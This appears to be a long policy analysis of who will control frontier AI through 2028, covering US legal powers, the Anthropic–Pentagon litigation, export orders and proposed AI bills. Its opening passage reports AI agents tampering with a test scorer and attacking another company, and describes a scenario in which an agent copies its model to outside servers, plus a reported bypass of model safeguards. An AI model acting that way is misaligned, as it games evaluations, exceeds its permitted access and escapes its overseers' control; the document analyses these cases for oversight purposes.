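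Woodward and Rogoyski reject the popular description of the models as having "gone rogue" because it distracts from the people who reduced the safeguards and isolated the test badly. They are right about responsibility, but their claim that the models did what they had been told to do fits the August findings poorly. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. OpenAI had asked them to break into test software, not to tamper with the scorer or attack another company.

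The incident is much weaker evidence that AI systems will hold power of their own in 2028. The agents depended on OpenAI's computers and were trying to score well on OpenAI's test. Once people understood what was happening, they could cut off access and pause training, and no agent could overrule them. Greenblatt's summary mentions no attempt by the agents to copy their model to outside servers. In the Diplomacy scenario, an agent called Nova does copy its model to outside servers, but its copies collect only about $140,000 before the developer, cloud companies and US Cyber Command shut them down.

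AI could keep control only if people were unable to switch it off or no longer dared to. Take-off describes the second case. A chief executive starts asking the company's model for strategic advice, and by 2030 managers approve nearly everything AI recommends because it is almost always right. Counting security incidents would not reveal this shift, because it requires no break-ins.

### What would prove these forecasts wrong

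Each version of the forecast that control will be divided can be proved wrong if the test is set in advance. The thresholds below are matters of judgement, but without them almost any outcome would count as confirming the forecast.

| Version | Prediction for the end of 2028 | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Division by capability | Officials and a few companies share decisions about the strongest models, and weaker ones circulate freely | Anyone can download a model that hacks as well as the best closed ones; or one side decides alone who gets the strongest models |
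| Division by country | Producer states decide which countries get frontier models | Neither producer refuses or limits a country's access in 2027 or 2028; or a country outside the two trains a frontier model |
| Anthropic's large American lead | Chinese models trail by 12 to 24 months | A Chinese model matches an American one less than a year old |
| Control by no one | Developers still lose track of their agents for days at a time | Outside evaluators have full access throughout 2028 and find that developers stop such behaviour within hours |
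| Lasting AI control | AI systems keep running against the wishes of the people responsible for them | Those people can still stop every important system, and do so when they choose |

The forecast that control will be divided by capability is the easiest to disprove, because it requires both a lasting gap between models and a working partnership between officials and companies. Control could still be divided by country if either condition failed, since a government can block foreign access to a closed model without such a partnership. That division would matter less, however, if a country that lost access could easily switch to an open model.

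Anthropic's two scenarios would both be wrong if Chinese models trailed by eight months at the end of 2028, because the gap would be smaller than in its favourable scenario and larger than in its bad one. The forecast that no one will have control is the hardest to test, because a year without reported incidents could mean either that developers have learned to direct their agents or that nobody has noticed what the agents are doing.

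## Whether the US government can make AI companies obey

During 2026, US officials tried several times to make AI companies do things they probably would not have done otherwise. Officials threatened Anthropic, forced it to withdraw two models, and asked it and others for concessions that no law required. The companies usually complied. The main exception was Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its Claude model without restrictions, and officials punished the company for it.

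### What existing law can compel

No federal law gives officials a general power to approve AI models before release. They have to rely on older laws that Congress wrote with factories, foreign enemies and weapons suppliers in mind.

| Power | What it can compel | What it cannot do | Use against AI developers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | A company must accept defence orders and fill them ahead of other customers' orders | Give the state ownership of the company | The defence secretary threatened Anthropic with it in February |
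| Export control law | A company must get a licence before it sends controlled technology abroad or gives foreigners access to it | Make a company build or supply anything | The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June |
| Emergency economic powers | Americans must stop dealings with foreign people, companies or countries that the president names | Control business between Americans | None known |
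| Procurement exclusion | Agencies and their contractors must stop using a supplier's products in certain government work | Stop the supplier from selling to anyone else | The Pentagon's action against Anthropic in March |

The Defense Production Act also lets officials demand information. In 2023 President Biden used it to make AI developers report large training runs and safety tests. President Trump revoked the requirement in January 2025. The Act works less well against a company that objects to the buyer's terms, because its regulations let a supplier refuse an order for something it does not sell or from a buyer who will not meet its usual terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that it had never sold Claude without limits on military use, but no court has decided whether that argument would succeed for an AI model.

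Under export control law, letting a foreigner use controlled technology inside the United States can count as an export. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. The law also exempts decisions made under it from the usual rules for court review of agency actions. A company that receives an order under this law therefore has good reason to comply before disputing it.

Under a 1977 law, the president can declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad and then block transactions in which a foreign country or its citizens have an interest. He might use this power to stop an American developer from serving Chinese customers, but it would give him little control over what the developer offers in the United States.

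None of these laws lets the president take over an AI company. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). President Truman had seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him six to three because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. The Defense Production Act then let the president requisition property, but Truman had not followed its procedure, and Congress let that part of the Act lapse in 1953. Congress had, by contrast, authorised the telephone takeover of 1918. A president who wanted to seize an AI company in 2027 would probably need a new statute.

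### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI could do.

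Anthropic could not enforce these terms by technical means. Once it had delivered a model to the Pentagon's systems, it could not see what users asked, change the model or shut it down. An officer who ignored the terms would have broken a contract, but Anthropic might never have found out. (A model can also learn in training to refuse certain requests, which became important later in court.)

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's executives on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said that his department would never give its other suppliers a veto. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without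 the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later observed that the two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. This was the most dangerous measure for the company, because it rents computers from Amazon and Google, which also sell services to the military.

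Hegseth never used the Defense Production Act. He signed the formal designation on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, who called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The email suggests that Pentagon officials saw the designation at least partly as a way to get a better deal.

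The Pentagon had a serious reason to dislike Anthropic's terms. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a supplier who can withhold critical technology, or set conditions on it, creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage. The institute, which supports the president, adds that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to him and to the public. Michael claimed that Anthropic's executives told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to cross one of their red lines. Few commanders would accept that, but the Pentagon could avoid the risk by choosing another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

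### Two courts and two statutes

The Pentagon had based its designation on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. In April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation under the other statute. Its judges did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict".

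In August Lin made her decision permanent. She found that officials had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by retaliating against it for criticising them, and had given it no chance to respond before they acted. The statute in her case defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do so, and by then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models. She also found that the statute did not allow Hegseth to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

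Anthropic argued, drawing on Youngstown, that the president had no authority to tell every agency to stop using its products. Lin held that the company had not shown this, although she blocked the agencies from carrying out his order on other grounds. Youngstown protects companies much better against seizure by a president than against his decision to stop buying from them.

The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon two to one on 25 September. The statute at issue covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic manipulated Claude simply by training it to refuse certain tasks (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, 2026). The majority held that the company's good intentions made no difference, because the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal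 Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought surrounding words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously" limited "manipulate" to hostile or deceptive acts.

Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the other statute, but the two courts disagreed about why officials had acted. Lin found that officials wanted to punish Anthropic for its public criticism. The D.C. Circuit's majority found that officials acted because the company refused a contract term, and noted that they had kept doing business with Anthropic during its years of public campaigning for AI safety.

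For now the Pentagon may remove Claude from its own systems and forbid contractors to use it on Pentagon work. The ruling doesn't cover the rest of the government. Still, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says the government "only had to win once" to create trouble for everyone who relies on Anthropic. The National Law Review gives the example of a contractor whose accounting or personnel software runs on Claude. Nobody is sure whether that counts as using Claude to perform a contract, so some contractors may remove it entirely. A fairly narrow ban could have some of the same effect as the boycott that Lin struck down.

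The ruling may not last. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 18 November, the government urged them to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the judges will probably agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and the Supreme Court could still make the final decision.

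Neither side has clearly won. Anthropic kept its two restrictions but lost business with the Pentagon. The Pentagon punished the company as a warning to others but didn't get the terms it wanted. According to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency, which is part of Hegseth's department, began using Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring.

Anthropic could afford to refuse. It told the California court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100 per cent and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. But by July Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year, and the D.C. Circuit noted reports that investors valued the company at over $900 billion. A smaller developer that sold mainly to the military could hardly have taken the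 same risk.

### A voluntary review and a compulsory withdrawal

The Trump administration first removed Biden's rules on AI safety reviews. By June it had changed direction and planned its own reviews, which Semafor described as "nominally voluntary". According to Gold's CNN report, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, the executive order of 2 June asked developers to submit advanced models to the government 30 days before release. In late June officials had not yet set up the reviews, so companies had no procedure to follow or refuse.

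On 12 June the Commerce Department relied instead on export control law, and ordered Anthropic to stop all foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable was a version of Mythos for the general public, with extra safeguards. Gold (2026) explains in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* that a government partner had found a way round those safeguards. Officials feared this would give users the full hacking ability of Mythos. CNN learned that the partner was Amazon, one of Anthropic's main suppliers of computing power. Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that similar ones worked on other companies' models.

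Anthropic complied the same day by switching the models off for everyone. The department relaxed the order for some trusted American organisations on 26 June and lifted it completely on 30 June, after 18 days.

In return, Anthropic made promises that covered more than the two models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that it had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards and releases for Mythos, Fable "and future models", according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. He said publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. No statute requires a company to get such approval before releasing a model to Americans.

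The department clearly prevailed in June, because it got the models withdrawn within hours and won concessions before it let them return. Its longer-term gains are less certain. Lutnick's letter, as Reuters describes it, sets no penalty for breaking the promises. But the department could issue another order, and Anthropic would have to expect one if it launched its next model over officials' objections.

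### The request to OpenAI and the August framework

In late June, while the order to Anthropic was still in force, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved customers. It cited no law. OpenAI agreed and delayed the full public launch. Sam Altman told his staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer".

OpenAI might have restricted the model anyway. Gold's source said that both OpenAI and the administration considered it about as capable as Mythos, and Anthropic had restricted an earlier version of Mythos in April without being ordered to. But Altman wrote on X that, while he had nothing against extensive safety testing, he did not like "the government picking the customers". OpenAI probably would not have let officials choose its customers unless it feared something worse, such as an order like Anthropic's. Its executives also saw cooperation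 as the way to get permission for a public launch.

So the White House prevailed with only a request, at least for a time. It is less clear who in the government was in charge. The request to OpenAI came from the White House and the order to Anthropic from the Commerce Department, and companies were confused about which agency was setting policy. Brad Carson, who heads Public First, the campaign group that Anthropic helps to fund, called the approach "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless". But he accepted that the government may recall dangerous models if it does so openly and fairly.

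The testing framework that followed in August offered a way to replace such requests with a regular procedure, but it covers only closed models. The administration had still not published it by mid-October, so outsiders could not tell what officials would do if a developer refused a test.

Developers that cannot read the rules cannot be sure they have satisfied them, so they may do more than officials would have asked. But the secrecy also prevents journalists and members of Congress from telling whether a company has skipped a test, so officials who want to avoid a fight can quietly overlook it. Officials have no legal power to enforce the framework, so it will matter only if they are willing to use another power against a company that ignores it.

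### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed the White House Accord, a one-page pledge to set up internal controls and outside auditing. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk, for SpaceX. The accord included no penalties and no timetable (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), though Trump has called it "morally binding".

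Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but declined to sign, and neither seems to have suffered for it so far. The Accord therefore doesn't cover two companies that own many of the data centres OpenAI and Anthropic rent. Their refusal also shows that a large company could turn down a personal request from the president. Perhaps they judged that officials cared less about them than about the developers of the most capable models.

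Four days before the Accord, the D.C. Circuit had ruled against Anthropic. That may have made signing look prudent, though a one-page pledge without penalties cost the signatories so little that they hardly needed pressure. The Accord became more specific on 3 December, when officials met the signatories and set dates, according to CNA (2026):

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
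| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how they will check, among other things, that models do not access computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of the board meet to review compliance |

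Outsiders will be able to check some of this, such as whether a company has an auditor on 1 January. But each company hires its own auditor, and nobody has announced what happens if the auditor finds a serious fault. By the test that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose for a working veto, the Accord now has deadlines but still lacks a way to stop anything. If a company misses a deadline and officials do nothing, that will be good evidence that the Accord leaves the companies in charge of their own safety.

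The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump had announced on 4 October, organised the meeting. (His administration has told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Force. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who runs the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memo against Anthropic. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. Stan points out that the Force has no statutory authority and no budget.

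On 15 October the Super Intelligence Force held its first official meeting and adopted a charter. This started a 120-day period, ending about 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the Force commissioned a study of AI risks and discussed no new laws or rules. Michael is to build a system for companies to report hacks, jailbreaks and other incidents. After an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, the Force's leaders warned companies that "delayed notification" and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated".

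The Force has no legal means to carry out that warning, but its leaders' offices do. Ferguson's commission, which is already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, can sue companies that deceive consumers. Michael's department can exclude suppliers from defence work. On 5 November the Justice Department set up its own task force, which will work with Clayton. It is supposed to protect American AI from foreign states, criminal gangs and fraudsters, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). It therefore has little reason to interfere with model releases, though prosecutors can pursue companies as well as individuals for fraud.

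The Force's leaders also hold other jobs, so a company that receives a request from the Force has to consider what they could do in those jobs. This gives them influence, but it depends on four officials who have other work to do and whom the president can dismiss at any time. Nobody outside the government can yet say whether any company has changed a plan because of the Force.

### Why companies comply when they could refuse

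Two accounts of these events are plausible: voluntary requests work because companies have a lot to lose by refusing, or the government's improvised interventions soon lapse and companies go back to policing themselves.

Anthropic's experience supports the first account, and courts offer companies only partial protection. Agencies began to cut Anthropic off within hours of Trump's announcement on 27 February, but Lin's first ruling came four weeks later and her final one took six months. Developers often replace their best models in less than six months, so even an unlawful order could keep a model off the market until it is no longer among the best.

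The D.C. Circuit's ruling has made refusal riskier. Under the National Law Review's interpretation, the Pentagon could now designate almost any software supplier that can update its product or cut off a customer for not paying. Seventeen former national security officials who asked the court to reconsider wrote that the ruling would let any administration "punish any company that falls out of favor", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They included several prominent members of the Biden administration, but Henderson, a Republican appointee, gave a similar warning in her dissent.

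However, companies may comply for reasons other than fear. They don't want their models to help criminals, and a launch that officials have approved may be easier to defend after an accident. Compliance alone is therefore weak evidence of fear. OpenAI's behaviour in June is better evidence, because it accepted a condition its chief executive said he disliked.

Good evidence supports the second account too. The order to Anthropic lasted 18 days, the Accord began without penalties or deadlines, and the Force discussed no new rules at its first meeting. Officials did not order the training pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in August and September. They also have reasons to let their interventions lapse, because they want American companies to stay ahead of China and want to use the models themselves. The Pentagon was still negotiating with Anthropic the day after it designated the company,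 and the White House was discussing cooperation on Mythos six weeks later.

But an intervention can still change what companies do after it ends. Every developer knew after June that the Commerce Department could take a model away from its customers in an afternoon. Anthropic's promises about future models also outlasted the order that led to them. If a developer launched a frontier model against officials' explicit advice and suffered no reprisal, that would be the clearest evidence that this effect had worn off. No such launch in 2026 is publicly known.

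Fear of reprisals seems to explain what happened to releases, but it explains much less about how companies run their safety work, where officials have mostly accepted promises. This difference could easily last until the end of 2028. The president can keep using these powers without Congress, and Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that a bill that went further would have to survive his veto. But the difference could end quickly if the D.C. Circuit or the Supreme Court narrowed the procurement statute, though that would not affect export controls.

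### Blocking a release and directing what companies build

So far the government has shown much more power to block releases than to direct what companies build. To direct what they build, officials would have to specify what they wanted and judge whether a company had delivered it.

No known action by officials in 2026 decided what a company trained. The order of 12 June came closest, because it applied to Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its customers. Those employees could not legally use the company's best models for 18 days, until the department relented. That probably did little harm, but a six-month order could seriously slow work on the next model at any developer that employs many foreign researchers. Export control law can therefore slow development, but it can't make a company develop something else.

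The Defense Production Act might give officials more power. They could place a large defence order with an AI company and insist that the company fill it before serving anyone else. If the order took up enough of the company's compute, it would delay the company's own research. But the company could still do the minimum, and officials might struggle to tell whether poor results came from a lack of effort or the difficulty of the work. To make Claude stop refusing certain tasks, officials would also need Anthropic's engineers to retrain it, and some might resign first.

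The government has had more success shaping models by paying for them. Anthropic willingly created Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, and allowed those users to do things its ordinary customers may not, such as offensive cyber operations. But the Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $200 million over two years, while the company's annualized revenue by July 2026 was more than 300 times that sum. A customer of that size can get its own version of a model, but it has little influence over the models the company builds for everyone else.

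## Whether new laws or public shareholdings will shift control

The government's power over AI releases in 2026 rested on old statutes and on companies' fear of reprisals. A court ruling or a change of mind in the White House could remove much of that power. A new statute would last longer and could cover decisions that officials have so far left to the companies, such as how they use a model before release. Some politicians would rather have the public own part of the companies, though owning shares is often a poor way to control what a company does.

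### The votes needed to override a veto

Democrats won 260 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November 2026, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*. They won the 260th seat by 317 votes after a recount in Minnesota, according to Commander (2026) in *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*. Two Louisiana seats go to runoffs on 12 December, and Republicans are favoured in both.

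President Trump has promised to veto bills he considers "insane". To override a veto, Congress needs two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber, or 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes (Outlook India, *Trump’s Veto Powers*, 2026).

| Chamber | Democrats | Republicans | Votes to override | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 260 | 175, if they win both runoffs | 290 | 30 |
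| Senate | 56 | 44 | 67 | 11 |

Even if every Democrat voted to override a veto, about one in six House Republicans and one in four Senate Republicans would have to join them. A bill Trump likes would still need four Republican votes in the Senate, because it takes 60 votes to end debate on most bills.

Few Republicans have publicly backed strict AI rules. By mid-November the FRONTIER Act, the most detailed bill on frontier models, had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This understates the bill's support, because many members vote for bills they did not sponsor. The Senate voted 73 to 25 that month to advance a bill on permits and electricity costs for data centres. But that was a procedural vote, and senators can agree more easily on cheaper electricity than on a power to switch off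 an American product.

Congress has overridden only one of Trump's 12 vetoes, according to Outlook India's *Trump’s ‘Mr Veto’ Strategy* (2026). That veto was of the annual defence authorisation bill, which sets military policy and which members of both parties are reluctant to lose. Congress could also pass AI rules by attaching them to bills like this, or to bills that fund the government or raise the debt ceiling. The president has to accept or reject a bill whole, so he could block an AI clause only by rejecting everything else in the bill. Trump expects to make deals after "a month or two" of vetoes, according to a Reuters report cited in Hindustan Times' *Trump says he will be ‘Mr Veto’*.

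But the clause must still be in the bill when it reaches him. Twice in 2025, opponents of state AI laws tried to override them by adding a provision to a larger bill. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the Senate removed the first provision by 99 votes to 1, and that the second, in a defence bill, also failed. Leaders of both parties now support adding chip restrictions to this year's defence bill. A power to stop American models has no such backing yet, and AP reported in December that lawmakers still had no clear consensus on the core of an AI law.

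Congress usually finishes the defence bill in December. The one after this year's should come at the end of 2027, and the following one would be too late to change much by the end of 2028.

Trump might well sign an AI law that didn't change who controls frontier models. In March the White House asked Congress to protect children, hold down electricity prices, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told AP that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with that list. Londono, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, also sees the veto as an opportunity for light-touch rules.

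Congress doesn't need the president's consent to investigate. From January, Democratic committee chairs can subpoena executives and documents, and might learn whether a company has skipped one of the government's voluntary tests. A committee cannot block a model's release, but it can embarrass a company into delaying it. Some incoming chairs are already lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own committees' jurisdiction, according to a Semafor report cited by Lau and colleagues.

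### What the main bills would let officials do

Several proposals would require AI companies to give the government information, but they differ in who could stop a model and how quickly. The full text of the original FRONTIER Act is available in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have released only an outline of their SAFE AI Act, described in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) sets out the main terms of the AI Kill Switch Act, which has Democratic and Republican sponsors. Anthropic has privately sent members of Congress its own draft, which the law firm Baker Botts summarises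 in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

| Proposal | Demand information | Require audits | Order corrections | Stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Launch reports, incident reports and regular summaries of risks from internal use | Yearly; also at least every six months for the largest developers | Auditors recommend them; regulations may make some compulsory | The commerce secretary, by emergency order |
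| FRONTIER Act, as Representative Lori Trahan is revising it | More incident reporting; disclosure of AI that helps build new AI | Adds audits of that work | No reported change | No reported change |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Safety frameworks and incident reports | An outside check of companies' work | Fines for violations; details to come | Emergency power against serious and immediate danger |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Incident reports and preserved records | None described | Homeland Security can order a company to slow a model or limit access | Homeland Security |
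| Anthropic's draft | Safety plans, model reports and incident reports | Regular outside reviews | None described | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request |

The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers that, over three years, took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI. Each would have to hire an auditor licensed by the Commerce Department and give it access to records, staff and systems. The auditor would send its report to the company and the department at the same time. The company would have 14 days to explain its response to any recommended corrections, and the auditor would then have seven days to judge whether that response was enough.

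If the auditor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or use inside the company. This would be a large change, because developers can use a new model privately for weeks before they release it, and no current law clearly lets an official halt that use for safety reasons.

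The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm would have to come from the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A risk is "imminent" if it is "present or impending". The definition sets no minimum probability, so the secretary would have wide discretion.

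Anthropic's draft has the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, but the risk must be near-term and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Baker Botts points out that no incident the leading developers have disclosed has caused that much harm. Officials could still use the power, because the draft's test concerns what a model could do next, but they would have to persuade a judge with forecasts and laboratory tests.

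Reporting rules can also fail when a company doesn't understand what is happening. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer has 72 hours to report a serious incident, starting when it knows enough to believe one has occurred. OpenAI did not realise for days that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, so a reporting deadline would not have helped during that time. An auditor already inside the company might have helped, but only if it had been watching the right records.

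The largest developers could afford many of the proposed fines. The FRONTIER Act would fine companies up to $1 million a day for each violation of its reporting and audit rules, while Anthropic's revenue in July was running at about $178 million a day. The AI Kill Switch Act would fine them up to $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order, about a ninth of that revenue. But the FRONTIER Act would also let the attorney general seek a court order enforcing its reporting and audit rules, which few executives would defy.

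The FRONTIER Act's timetable limits what it could achieve by the end of 2028. If Congress passed it with the defence bill in December 2027, companies would have until December 2028 to publish their safety frameworks, and the department would have until about June 2028 to write rules for licensing auditors. The largest developers would then have a year from the first available licence to hire an auditor, so regular assessments might not begin until the second half of 2029. The secretary could presumably use the emergency power to stop a model much sooner, because it doesn't depend on licensed auditors, but might not yet have a reliable way to know when to use it.

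### How officials could abuse these powers

An official who could stop a model for safety reasons could also use that power to punish a company or help its competitor. One of the two courts in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon found that officials had already retaliated against the company. This risk is the best reason to prefer the lighter regulation that Londono wants. Trump's appointees would hold any emergency powers created by a 2027 law until January 2029, so some Democrats may hesitate to create them.

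The FRONTIER Act includes several safeguards. The secretary would have to set out in writing the facts behind a final order and state what would lead the department to lift it. The department would have to use any methods it had already published for testing the risk. Orders could also expire, or be suspended or set aside, presumably by a court. But an order would take effect as soon as the company received it, so the company might lose its customers to a competitor before winning its case. The secretary would also have to consult the department's senior AI security official, but would not need that official's agreement.

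Anthropic's draft gives companies much more protection. The Commerce Department would have to convince a judge before it could halt a model, and no other federal agency could suspend one. Depending on the final wording, the draft might prevent a repeat of the June order against Anthropic. In that case, it would give the government a new formal authority but reduce its practical power, an outcome in which Anthropic has an obvious interest. A judge can act within hours in an emergency, so the requirement would not necessarily make the department's power to halt a model too slow to use.

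Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer promise "due process" but have not yet said what it would involve. How they define it matters more than the length of the bill. If officials must go to court before issuing an order, companies will find it easier to resist a weak or vindictive one. Without that requirement, the threat of an order will influence companies even when officials never issue one.

Other members of Congress want much more federal control. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency is in place. Representative Pramila Jayapal would require AI companies worth $1 billion or more to obtain a charter from Congress and renew it every ten years, and would require federal approval before high-risk systems are released (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches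 Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026)). Either plan would take major decisions away from the companies. Neither seems likely to attract 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators unless a disaster changes the politics.

### State laws and federal preemption

States can make laws that Trump cannot veto. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027, with a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents. Tech Times lists Illinois as a third state with a frontier safety law.

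The California and New York laws give officials information and grounds to sue, but no general power to switch off a model. They also have influence outside the two states, because anyone can read a safety framework published for California. If a developer broke its published promises, regulators elsewhere could use them as evidence against it.

Congress can override, or preempt, state AI laws. The president has much less power to do so alone. In December 2025 Trump ordered his administration to challenge these laws in court and withhold some federal grants from states that kept them. Legal experts told Axios's *AI+ Government* that the order relied on a flimsy reading of the Constitution. By June 2026 the effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

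The dispute over whether to preempt state laws may be the biggest obstacle to a federal law. In June Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. It combined compulsory audits with a three-year ban on state laws about how companies develop models, but left states free to regulate how people use them (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Trahan's office confirmed that the ban would override a California law requiring summaries of training data, according to Tech Times.

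Two technology trade groups supported the draft, and the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, criticised it (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft could not serve as a basis for "productive dialogue". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought its preemption would make it harmful overall.

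Democrats now have the votes to protect state laws, but doing so could cost them Republican support. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, and Obernolte has not signed on to the changes. The SAFE AI Act outline would also let states pass stricter laws than the federal one. Obernolte's supporters want uniform national standards to avoid "a patchwork of state regulations" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Without preemption of state laws, the companies have less reason to ask Republicans to vote for a federal law.

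If Congress remains deadlocked, states will probably write most of the binding American rules for frontier developers through 2028. Democrats won six more governorships in November, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more states, by Lau and colleagues' count. Their new laws will probably require companies to disclose more. A state could try to forbid the sale of a dangerous model within its borders, but the company would sue, and the case could easily outlast the model's time at the frontier.

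### What the European Commission can do

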